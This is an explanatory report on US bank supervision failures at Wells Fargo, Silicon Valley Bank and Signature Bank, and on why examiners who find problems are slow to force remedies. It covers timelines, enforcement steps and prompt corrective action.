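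### What the examiners learned and did

After the scandal broke, staff from another part of the OCC went through the Wells Fargo team's records for *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). The Treasury's inspector general also interviewed the examiners for *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020). Together the two reviews give an unusually complete timeline.

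| Date | What the examiners learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Employees had reported 521 cases of improper selling in nine months | Questioned the head of the branch network in January |
| March 2010 | The bank had no company-wide system for handling complaints | Issued an MRA |
| June 2010 | Cheating on sales incentives was the most common complaint, with 707 cases pending | Looked at 14 ethics complaints of all kinds |
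| September 2010 | They knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal | Recorded this, but did not require an assessment |
| July 2011 | Cheating on incentives was still the most common complaint | Replaced a planned review of staff pay with a smaller one of internal audit |
| May 2013 | The bank was slow to supply its notes on customer complaints | Examined consumer protection without testing any complaints |
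| January 2014 | After newspaper reports, managers said they had dismissed 30 people | Planned a review for the next fiscal year |
| February to April 2015 | The branch network had no formal system for overseeing sales | Issued an MRA |
| May to June 2015 | Los Angeles sued the bank, and 230 employees had left after an internal investigation | Examined sales across the bank and issued five MRAs |
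| July 2016 | Further reports from the bank and its consultants confirmed the problem | Concluded that the bank had engaged in unsafe or unsound practices |
| September 2016 | | Issued a public order and a $35 million fine |

On January 13, 2010, the examiners questioned Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, known as the community bank. She told them that the bank received many complaints because its culture encouraged valid ones, which it then investigated and dealt with. She added that incentive pay made up no more than 10 to 20 percent of branch employees' cash pay. Her answer did not explain why employees had so much to report. Many of the complaints were evidently true, since the bank's own figures showed that 242 employees had resigned or lost their jobs over such cases in 2009. The OCC's reviewers found no sign that the examiners asked the bank to analyse the cause.

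Several later examinations could have uncovered the cause, but none tested the bank's sales. In 2010 the examiners checked how the bank handled ethics complaints and were satisfied with the 14 cases they sampled. In 2011 they cited that check as a reason to drop whistleblowing from a fraud examination. They had also planned a 66-day review of pay for staff below executive level that year, possibly with a survey or a sample of pay plans. It became a 20-day review of how internal auditors covered pay, and its report drew no conclusions about pay itself.

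The examination of May 2013 came closest to uncovering the sales abuses. The examiners planned to study the sales strategy, the incentive scheme and a sample of complaints. In November they wrote in an internal memo that they had not been able to fully assess the community bank's consumer protection programme, because it was complex and they were short of staff. Yet in January 2014 they told the bank that they had found nothing in the incentive scheme to encourage "aggressive or egregious sales practices". Their letter did mention that the review was high-level and had not tested employees' allegations. Even so, executives could point to a recent examination that had found nothing wrong with the scheme.

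By then the Los Angeles Times had described the problem in two articles, in October and December 2013. Its sources included former employees and lawsuits workers had filed in California. One employee said managers made staff stay late and call friends and relatives if they had not opened enough accounts that day. The reporters had none of the examiners' legal powers, but they had talked to sales staff. When the examiners reviewed complaints in February 2015, they mainly met the community bank's managers. They judged its oversight of complaints satisfactory, although the OCC still had an open finding on the subject.

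### What the bank told the examiners

The examiners met senior managers in January 2014 to discuss the newspaper's reports, and heard that the bank had dismissed 30 people. They considered this insignificant in a workforce of about 200,000. The OCC had already received a figure of 242 departures in 2009, which would have been a better comparison. The bank's investigation of simulated funding alone led 230 employees to leave by the end of 2014, but the examiners did not learn this until May 2015. According to charges that the OCC brought in 2020, even that number was misleading, because the community bank was dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct.

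The OCC also accused Russ Anderson, the community bank's chief risk officer from 2004 to 2016, of misleading examiners twice in 2015. When they asked whether pressure to sell was driving employees away, she allegedly answered that "no one loses their job because they did not meet sales goals." She also allegedly had information about dismissals removed from a memo sent to a board committee and then to the OCC. Russ Anderson denies the accusations. In January 2025 the acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, ruled against her in the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), but the agency settled before an appeals court could review the decision.

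The evidence against the bank itself is stronger because the bank admitted the conduct. In a February 2020 agreement with the Justice Department, Wells Fargo acknowledged that leaders of the community bank had impeded the OCC's examinations in February and May 2015 by playing down the sales pressure and the extent of the misconduct. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, concluded that the bank's senior leaders later misled Congress as well about how far they had complied with regulators' orders, according to The Hill's *House report says Wells Fargo misled lawmakers about regulatory failures*.

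The obstruction that the bank admitted took place in 2015, five years after the examiners first asked about the complaints. It may have led the examiners to underestimate the fraud once they were looking for it, but it cannot explain why they had not looked earlier.

### Why the examiners waited

Examiners told the inspector general that they had trusted the bank because of its solid reputation, and that its executives' explanations had seemed reasonable and unrehearsed. Russ Anderson recalled that the bank had given her the job of improving its relationship with the OCC and that she eventually had the regulators "very happy with us". The examiners' trust could reflect cultural capture, though an examiner with no particular sympathy for bankers might also have trusted a bank that had come through the financial crisis well. But the examiners did have some doubts. In 2010 and again in 2012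 they wrote that the high level of complaints might be connected with the sales goals, a correct suspicion that they did not test.

The examiners also thought that other work mattered more. They told the inspector general that deposits had never been a high risk and that banks do not fail because of deposit products. After the crisis, the team had two big enforcement orders to handle, one on mortgage foreclosures and one on money laundering controls at Wachovia, a bank that Wells Fargo had bought in 2008. The examiner-in-charge cancelled other examinations to free up staff, which is consistent with the shrinking reviews of 2011 and 2013. The examiners were right that fake accounts would not bankrupt Wells Fargo, but under the OCC's handbook, they were supposed to do some testing even in low-risk areas. A finding based on complaints alone might not meet the agency's 2026 standards for an MRA,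 but those standards did not exist in 2010.

The examiners also blamed a rigid planning process. They set their strategy 6 to 18 months ahead and found it hard to change, so the review they planned in January 2014 did not start until February 2015. Yet OCC teams may revise their strategy during the year. When Los Angeles sued the bank on May 4, 2015, this team began a new examination immediately and issued five findings by June 26. The rules had not changed since the newspaper's reports, but a public lawsuit made the problem harder to put off.

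Specialists in operational risk, enterprise risk and compliance each reviewed part of the subject, but no one on the team seems to have had the job of finding out why there were so many complaints. From March 2012 to September 2016, the OCC itself received 14 whistleblower cases about sales at Wells Fargo, and the team had no documents on file for eight of them. The agency kept such cases in three systems, none of which tracked a case from start to finish.

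The March 2010 MRA on complaints shows how a problem can go unfixed for years without anyone deciding to drop it. The bank was supposed to build its new system by April 2011. Examiners extended the deadline three times, then closed the MRA in October 2013 although the bank had not finished, and moved the remaining work into a broader MRA due in January 2016. The work was still unfinished in September 2016, when the OCC made it part of its public order. Better follow-up might have revealed more customer complaints, but it would have done less to explain employees' reports, because the bank's new process did not cover whistleblowers.

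The examiners addressed the first of their 2015 findings to Tolstedt, whose own division it criticised, and the next five to John Stumpf, who was both chairman and chief executive. But OCC policy required them to inform the board or one of its committees, the people best placed to enforce the findings.

The examiners seem to have cut back their reviews mainly because of their priorities, and the complaints did not change those priorities partly because the examiners trusted the bank. The OCC later removed Bradley Linskens as head of the team of 60 examiners, the journalist Danielle Ivory reported. The agency set up a central system for tracking whistleblower cases in May 2017 and now requires large-bank teams to analyse complaints at least once a year.

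### The cases against executives

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties: $35 million to the OCC, $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the SEC. Its penalties and compensation to customers totaled more than $5 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

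The OCC also pursued 11 former executives, an unusual number. Together they paid more than $43 million, including $17.5 million from Stumpf and $17 million from Tolstedt, who both accepted lifetime bans from banking. Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges, and she avoided prison.

The last three cases ended differently. In January 2025 Hsu ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and two former heads of internal audit, David Julian and Paul McLinko, to pay $8.5 million between them. All three appealed, and in April the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000. In October it settled with Russ Anderson without a payment and withdrew her ban from the industry, though she must show her settlement order to any bank that hires her.

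The OCC maintains that all its cases were justified. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge who heard the three cases inside the agency, suspected that the OCC expected to lose in the appeals courts, which had become less willing to let agencies try cases themselves. It might not have lost, since an appeals court in Chicago later upheld the FDIC's use of similar proceedings, though Law360's *In 'Close' Call, 7th Circ. Backs FDIC In-House Enforcement* reports that the court considered the question close. Because the three cases were settled, no appeals court ruled on whether the OCC's accusations were true.

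### The cap on the bank's growth

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises Wells Fargo's parent company, forbade the bank to grow beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had held at the end of 2017. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but it had to stay below the limit until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve also required every director to sign the order and told the board in writing that it had not met supervisors' expectations. The bank agreed to replace four directors within the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

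Executives told investors they expected to complete the work in 2018, but it took more than seven years. The Federal Reserve rejected the bank's plans several times, as InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) recounts. Tim Sloan, who had succeeded Stumpf as chief executive, left in March 2019. The House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report* concluded that the bank was then no closer to complying with regulators' orders than when he took over in 2016, and that it had routinely missed deadlines and submitted incomplete plans. Charlie Scharf, whom the bank hired from outside in late 2019, submitted a new plan in 2020 and an independent review of the results in 2024.

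The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, and ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026. By then Wells Fargo's other enforcement actions from the 2010s had also ended, seven of them in less than five months of 2025. The only public action still in force was a 2024 agreement with the OCC about money laundering controls. Most of the actions that ended did so after Donald Trump returned to office, so regulators may have become easier to satisfy. But Michael Barr, who had led supervision at the Federal Reserve under Joe Biden, agreed that the bank had met the standard for lifting the cap, though he warned that it had more work to do.

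The cap kept Wells Fargo's leaders working on the bank's wider controls for years after the scandal had faded. It did not stop the fake accounts, because the bank had already abolished its branch sales quotas in 2016, after the scandal became public. Delay had brought almost no consequences under the 2010 MRA, and investors did not know that the finding existed. The cap meant that each year of delay was another year without growth, and investors talked about it constantly. Even so, more than a year passed without much progress before Sloan left. The bank also had other orders to satisfy and a new chief executive, so the cap was not the only reason for the improvement.

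In 2018 the bank expected the cap to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million. One later estimate put the total at about $39 billion by 2025, but it assumes Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as other banks, which is uncertain for a bank recovering from a scandal. An earlier version of the estimate left out the billions the bank spent on repairs. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, Wells Fargo's assets barely changed while its rivals' assets grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

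The asset cap hurt mainly shareholders, but it also hurt customers. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reported that when companies rushed to borrow at the start of the pandemic in 2020, Wells Fargo struggled to lend them enough and turned away some deposits.

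## What did the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank find before it failed?

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, its examiners had 31 open findings. Only one was about interest-rate risk, which did the most damage, and in it the examiners told the bank to improve a model rather than hold safer assets. Unlike the examiners at Wells Fargo, who had accepted a manager's reassuring explanation, those at Silicon Valley Bank criticized its managers, but mostly over issues other than interest-rate risk.

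The bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Their deposits grew rapidly during 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose steeply in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

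In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own work, known as the Barr report after Michael Barr, who led it. It also released 25 related documents, including letters to the bank, as *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*. In September, its Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a more detailed history, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

### From a regional team to a dedicated one

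The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank together with California's regulator. Until 2021 the bank was in the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks, those with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. About three examiners worked on it regularly, and others joined them for particular examinations. Supervisors spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, although its assets grew from almost $70 billion to more than $100 billion.

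A scoring model guided how the team spent its time. Officials told the Federal Reserve OIG that it was designed for community banks. It recommended 50 hours a year on liquidity, even though examiners had written in March 2019 that the bank's funding was concentrated and could be withdrawn at short notice. The team worked more hours in total than the model recommended, but one interviewee still called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve classed the bank as low risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and cancelled five examinations.

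The bank's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but tougher standards applied only once its four-quarter average reached that level, in mid-2021. In March 2021 the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people, which would bring the team to 20, and the Board of Governors approved the last of them in June. The San Francisco Fed picked a team leader that month and two senior managers in August. It did not finish staffing the team until August 2022, by which time the bank had $211 billion in assets.

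No bank had moved between the two programmes since Congress created the tougher standards after the 2008 crisis, and the Federal Reserve had no written procedure for such a move. Officials also did not want to appear to apply large-bank rules early. The inspector general found no evidence that large-bank examiners had joined any examination of the bank before the move. The threshold had been $50 billion until 2018, when the Board raised it after a change in the law. The Barr report estimates that the increase delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

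### Fifteen months with the old ratings

The regional team completed its last ratings in May 2021, during the changeover, giving the bank a 2 overall and a 1, the best grade, for liquidity. That autumn the new team found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity. It proposed a lower liquidity grade and discussed lowering the management grade too. Officials in Washington and San Francisco decided to wait six months to gather more evidence, partly because they were reluctant to overturn ratings that were only a few months old. The bank did not formally receive the new ratings until August 17, 2022. For more than nine months, the bank had six open findings about its liquidity management while still holding the top grade for liquidity.

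| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Concentrated deposits that could leave quickly | Issued an MRA on liquidity management; rated liquidity 1 |
| February 2021 | Serious weaknesses in information technology | Planned an informal enforcement action, then dropped it |
| May 2021 | Risk management had not kept up with growth | Rated the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
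| November 2021 | Weak stress tests and emergency funding plans | Issued six liquidity findings; left ratings unchanged |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three MRIAs |
| June 2022 | Large unrealised losses on bonds | Put the parent company on an internal watch list |
| August 2022 | Deficient governance | Cut the overall and management ratings to 3 and liquidity to 2; planned an informal action |
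| November 2022 | Unreliable interest-rate model | Issued one MRA; left the market-risk rating at 2 |
| December 2022 | Liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110 percent of capital the previous autumn | Briefed the Board of Governors |

The delay came as the bank's unrealised losses on bonds were growing, from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to about $17.7 billion a year later, which was more than its $15.5 billion in capital. In the winter of 2021 it could have sold bonds or bought protection against rising rates quite cheaply. But a lower liquidity rating might not have prompted it to do so, because the examiners were then objecting to its planning and testing rather than to the bonds.

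### Which findings named the danger

According to Barr's letter introducing his review, the 31 open findings were about three times the average for similar banks. They covered the following subjects:

| Subject | Open findings | Of which MRIAs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 | 7 |
| Liquidity management | 6 | 2 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 3 |
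| Lending and credit losses | 3 | 0 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| Interest-rate model | 1 | 0 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 |

The liquidity findings of November 2021 came closest to predicting the run. Examiners told the bank to distinguish better between types of depositor when estimating who might leave, and to test whether its emergency sources of cash would work. But they had reviewed the bank's practices separately from the cash and bonds it held. The governance findings were also correct, since a stronger board might have questioned the bonds, but a director could have read them without learning that the bonds were dangerous.

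In their letter of August 2022, the examiners wrote that the bank's balance sheet reduced some of the risk from its rapid growth, because 64 percent of its assets were in cash and fixed-income securities, and nearly all of the securities were government-backed. Government backing protected the bank against default, but not against the securities losing value as interest rates rose. Two months earlier, the Board's surveillance staff had named the bank's parent among the firms with the highest unrealised losses, and warned that such firms might have to sell securities at a loss if depositors withdrew their money. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Barr report, reports that the parent had failed the San Francisco Fed's quarterly earnings screen since early 2022.

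The bank used a model to simulate how changes in interest rates would affect it. In November 2022, eight months after rates began to rise, examiners told the bank that the simulations were unreliable and had given it a false sense of safety. They were right, but they issued an ordinary Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), which was less urgent than seven of the findings on technology and suppliers. Correcting the model would have shown managers the problem but not fixed it. By then the bank had dropped its hedges against higher rates because it expected rates to fall.

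The examiners also decided in November 2022 to propose cutting the bank's grade for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3, but planned to tell the bank early in 2023, along with its other ratings. The team had proposed an in-depth review of interest-rate risk but put governance and internal audit first. It eventually scheduled the review for May 2023, and the bank failed in March.

The examiners described the danger best in an internal memo of December 1, 2022. Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the examiners warned that the bank would take material losses if it had to sell bonds to pay them. But they sent the memo to Federal Reserve officials, not to the bank, and presented the losses as a longer-term risk. In January 2023 staff proposed no change to the liquidity rating, and the Federal Reserve OIG saw no sign that they had considered the uninsured deposits. When the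 bank failed, its overall rating was still 3, which by definition means that failure is unlikely.

The examiners' superiors did not notice the problem either. For 2022, the Board's staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the ability of its Silicon Valley Bank team. The Barr report points out that the Board's staff both take part in supervisory decisions and grade the Reserve Banks on them, so examiners may defer to the Board's staff.

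### The agreement that stayed in draft

Supervisors twice planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which a bank agrees to correct its problems. In February 2021 they told the bank to expect one about its technology. They then learned that the Board's lawyers would have to review it, and after talking to California's regulator they chose to monitor the bank instead. Staff told Barr's reviewers that they had dropped the memorandum because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

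The second attempt followed the downgrade of August 2022, which under the Federal Reserve's rating system normally leads to an informal action. The San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and California's regulator all helped draft the action, and they delayed it while they considered whether the next examinations would add anything. The work took more than seven months, according to a passage of the Barr report quoted by bankregblog, a blog on bank regulation, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. California's regulator was due to review the draft again when the bank failed.

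A quicker agreement might not have saved the bank, because the draft drew on the 2021 liquidity examination and the 2022 governance examination, neither of which had dealt with the bonds. The one firm consequence of the downgrade was that in September 2022 the Board restricted the parent company from buying other financial firms, which limited new risks but did not address the bonds the bank already owned.

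### Why did they miss it?

The Barr report blames the bank's managers and directors first, then supervisors who underestimated the risks and were slow to act on those they saw. It also blames policy changes under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this. Barr's reviewers admitted it was hard to judge how much this pressure affected Silicon Valley Bank. Their best examples of its effect are the deferred ratings of 2021 and the dropped technology agreement.

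The inspector general put more weight on the teams' methods. The regional examiners had seen that risk management was weak, but gave the bank good grades because it was profitable and had plenty of cash. The large-bank examiners concentrated on risk management and paid too little attention to the bank's worsening finances. These methods explain the neglect of the bank's bonds in 2022 better than the policy changes do. Supervisors spent 24,719 hours on the bank that year, more than three times as many as in 2019, and issued plenty of criticism, so neither a lack of time nor a general reluctance to criticise can fully account for it.

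In its preliminary review of April 2023, GAO similarly concluded that supervisors of both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had raised concerns but had not escalated them in time. GAO treated rapid growth as a warning sign at both banks, as CCUL, a credit union association, noted in its summary.

Critics in the industry accepted that supervisors had failed but rejected Barr's account of the policy changes. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) argued that if the inspector general was right about the causes, it would be a mistake to weaken banks' procedural protections because of the Barr report. But the inspector general did not rule out the policy changes as a cause, and one Board official told his office that the Board had understood the 2018 law as a message to reduce the burden of supervision. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's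 own rate increases instead of the 2018 law. The rate increases caused the bond losses, but they don't explain why examiners paid so little attention to those losses.

In 2026 Bowman, who had long wanted an outside review, hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. She announced its first findings on September 18, according to the journalist Liezel Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026). Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed unclear authority and a long-standing culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 changes had not caused the delays, and that Quarles had stepped down in October 2021, before the vulnerabilities were most apparent.

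Starling and Barr agree that examiners were afraid to act without more proof, but disagree about why. The fear predated Quarles's policies, since Beim heard about it at the New York Fed in 2009. But the date Quarles left is weak evidence against his influence, because staff don't immediately forget what a superior wanted. Officials also postponed the bank's ratings in the autumn Quarles left.

Starling's independence is in dispute. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026) reported that Quarles had done work for the firm and that several former Federal Reserve employees had refused to be interviewed. Senators raised Quarles's connection to Starling in a June 3 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), the first report mainly assessed the three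 earlier government reviews.

The second of four planned reports came out on November 30, after interviews with current and former officials. According to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese news item, Starling concluded that supervisors had done a great deal of work without resolving the central interest-rate risk, and that the Federal Reserve's problems were persistent and not limited to particular officials or policies. These conclusions agree with much of what the inspector general found. The final report is due in early 2027.

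The Barr report did not mention that Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, and Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution complained to American Banker about the omission. The inspector general's office looked into Becker's role and heard of no case in which he had influenced supervision. Officials had considered removing him from the board after the bank's downgrade, but kept him because his departure might have revealed the confidential rating.

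### Empty posts at Signature Bank

Signature Bank of New York, which the FDIC supervised, failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. According to JD Supra's summary, the FDIC's own review, published the same day as the Barr report, also found poor governance and weak liquidity management at a fast-growing bank. But the FDIC had struggled to fill its posts for large-bank examiners in the New York region. From 2020, an average of about 40 percent of them had no permanent holder, and the FDIC completed some reviews of Signature late or not at all. More staff would probably have helped at Signature, but the team at Silicon Valley Bank had filled its posts seven months before the failure and still put off the interest-rate review.

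## Why do supervisors find problems and then not force a remedy?

Supervisors can criticise a bank fairly easily, but they need more evidence and the agreement of more people to force it to change. Officials who wait for both seldom face consequences for the delay, because most weak banks do not fail in any given year. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but neither agency took an enforcement action before the banks failed, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

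### The steps from a comment to an order

US agencies have eight main ways to press a bank to change, and they can skip steps when a problem is urgent. The table lists the standards that apply in late 2026.

| Step | Who decides | What they must show | What the bank stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | The examiners | A weakness too minor for an MRA | Nothing directly, though the weakness can count against its rating |
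| MRA | The examiners, after senior officials review the draft | A foreseeable risk of serious financial harm, or a breach of banking law | Its rating, or its chance to avoid an enforcement action |
| MRIA (Federal Reserve only) | The same people | The same, plus a need for priority | The same, but sooner |
| Rating downgrade | At the OCC, the examiner-in-charge; for the Federal Reserve's largest firms, a committee | That the bank fits the definition of a lower grade | Cheaper deposit insurance and easy approval for mergers |
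| Informal agreement | Senior officials and lawyers, with the bank's consent | No fixed legal standard | Its privacy, if broken promises lead to a public order |
| Public order | The agency's head or board, or their delegates | An unsafe or unsound practice, or a breach of law | Money, through fines for each day it disobeys |
| Restriction on business | The same people, often as part of an order | The same, though some limits follow automatically from low capital or a poor rating | Growth, mergers or dividends |
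| Removal of a manager | The agency's head or board | Misconduct, a resulting loss or gain, and dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety | The manager, who also loses a career in banking |

The same rating can lead to different consequences at different agencies. GAO compared their policies in a second report, also called *Bank Supervision* (November 2024). At the Federal Reserve, a CAMELS rating of 3 generally leads to an informal agreement, and a 4 or 5 to a formal action. Under the OCC's policy, a 3 will probably lead to a formal action. Given Silicon Valley Bank's final rating, the OCC would therefore probably have sought a formal action, whereas the Federal Reserve was still drafting an informal agreement.

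### The will to act

After the 2008 crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which assesses bank supervision around the world, studied why many countries with similar banking rules had fared very differently. *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010) attributed part of the difference to supervisors' ability to act and their will to act. Ability comes from legal powers, staff and organisation. Will is harder to create because it means making unpopular decisions and questioning what everyone else believes. It depends on a clear mandate, independence from politicians and bankers, and public support for officials who object during a boom. Two of the paper's seven authors, Jonathan Fiechter and Michael Hsu, later dealt with the problem at the OCC.

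Saying that supervisors lacked the will to act is circular if the only evidence is that they didn't act. It is more informative to look at what discourages them from acting. *Acting under uncertainty* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, notes that supervisors have no explicit statement of how much risk they should accept when they act or decline to act. An examiner who acts on weak evidence can expect the bank to complain, but waiting for better evidence looks careful unless the bank fails.

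### Slow agreement and weak legal force

The layers of review between a finding and an order take time, particularly at the Federal Reserve, which in November 2024 had no deadline for completing complicated enforcement actions. GAO found that the Federal Reserve downgraded one large bank in June 2022 and took about ten months to issue an informal action. The Federal Reserve must often coordinate with a state regulator, whose timetable it cannot control. The OCC has a target even though it also consults widely. It aims to present a proposed action to the bank within 180 days of starting the examination that revealed the problem.

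GAO had earlier warned that the Federal Reserve's reliance on staff judgement could make escalation inconsistent, according to ABA Banking Journal. In 2024 GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

GAO found that some FDIC managers consulted examiners too little. It interviewed the examination teams for four banks, and examiners on two of those teams said managers had changed or deleted important findings without their input. One examiner-in-charge found out only on seeing the final report as it went to the bank. GAO recommended formal meetings, like those at the other two agencies. Such meetings make it harder for one manager to suppress a finding, but they also let more people ask for further evidence.

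The weak legal force of an MRA adds to the delay. A bank must respond to an MRA, but an agency cannot issue an order just because the bank has not fixed the problem. It must show that the underlying conduct is unsafe or unsound or breaks a law. If the bank contests the order, the agency has to prove this to an administrative judge and perhaps later to an appeals court. By contrast, once an order is final, the agency can fine the bank just for disobeying it.

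Agencies can strengthen their position by turning guidance on good management into enforceable standards. The OCC did so for large banks in 2014, and its examiners told GAO that this helped them escalate concerns. The Federal Reserve has relied on guidance, and its 2021 regulation bars enforcement actions for breaches of guidance. GAO concluded that this reliance on guidance may have contributed to the delay at Silicon Valley Bank. Federal Reserve officials replied that they could already act against any unsafe or unsound practice. They were right, but they would have had to prove that poor governance was unsafe at a bank that was still profitable. The FDIC proposed enforceable standards in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

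Enforceable standards help only if examiners have investigated the problem. The OCC's standards covered Wells Fargo from 2014, but its examiners only found out in 2015 how the bank controlled its sales.

### Good profits, frightened depositors and politicians

Risky banks often earn good profits until the risk materialises. The IMF paper *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) observes that supervisors find it especially hard to challenge a bank with healthy profits and contented shareholders. Suppose a bank's strategy has a 5 percent chance of causing a disastrous loss in any year. The chance that it causes none in five years is about 77 percent (0.95⁵). An examiner who objects at the start will therefore probably still look wrong five years later, even though the objection was sound.

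Supervisors also worry that strong action will frighten depositors. Adrian and colleagues note that officials hesitate when they cannot assess how markets will react. This concern is reasonable for a public order against a weak bank, although the law lets an agency delay publishing an order if publication would seriously threaten the bank's safety. But the concern does not explain delays over confidential steps. At Silicon Valley Bank, officials postponed a lower liquidity rating and never finished an informal agreement, neither of which depositors would have learned about.

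Politicians sometimes intervene on behalf of a particular bank. In April 1987, five US senators met federal regulators to discuss Lincoln Savings, a California savings institution whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for all five. Soon afterwards, examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government take control of Lincoln. Their superiors at the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington took the case away from them and ordered a new examination. Lincoln failed in 1989, costing the government about $3 billion. The board had a new chairman who distrusted the San Francisco staff, so the senators may not have determined the outcome.

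### Forbearance and automatic triggers

Supervisors sometimes practise forbearance, deliberately delaying action in the hope that a weak bank will recover. In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open. Their owners had little left to lose, and many gambled on property. The savings crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion, only part of it because of forbearance. But forbearance has also worked. After Mexico stopped paying its debts in 1982, several of the largest US banks might have been insolvent if regulators had made them write off their Latin American loans at once. Regulators let them recognise the losses gradually, and most survived.

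Congress limited forbearance in 1991 by creating prompt corrective action, which requires the agencies to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls. The law uses several measures of capital, including its ratio to risk-weighted assets and its ratio to total assets.

| Category | Share of risk-weighted assets | Share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
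| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The agency must do more, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less | The agency must usually close the bank within 90 days |

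The record of prompt corrective action is disappointing. GAO reported in 2011 that, among banks that had gone through the process for lack of capital since 2008, every one that failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. Officials still thought that it made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. GAO could not observe how large the fund's losses on the same banks would have been without it.

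The main weakness of capital triggers is that capital usually falls late, after borrowers have stopped paying. Managers can also hide the fall, as IndyMac did by backdating new capital with its regulator's approval. At Silicon Valley Bank the triggers had no effect, because the bank did not have to subtract its unrealised bond losses from its regulatory capital. *Act early or pay later* (2025), another BIS paper, notes that the banks in the 2023 turmoil met the quantitative requirements that applied to them.

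GAO asked Congress in March 2024 to consider triggers based on signs other than capital, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. A 2010 law had already required the Federal Reserve to set early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies, based on more than capital, by January 2012. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it. Its officials warned GAO that a bank facing penalties for running down its emergency cash might hoard the cash in a crisis, when it was meant to be used. They also said that traders who knew a market price would trigger penalties might try to move the price. In a May 2026 speech, *The quest for supervisory effectiveness*, Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the BIS, also doubted that rules alone can identify the main risks in time.

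A time limit would avoid most of these difficulties. Adrian and colleagues suggest that stronger action could become mandatory when a bank has not corrected a problem within a set period. In August 2023 the FDIC adopted a milder version, telling examiners to consider escalating any finding still uncorrected after one examination cycle, and to explain in writing if they chose not to. Such a rule might have forced the OCC to decide whether to escalate its 2010 finding about complaints at Wells Fargo, instead of repeatedly extending the deadline. It would have done little at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed only about four months after supervisors issued the finding on its interest-rate model.

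### The standards of 2026

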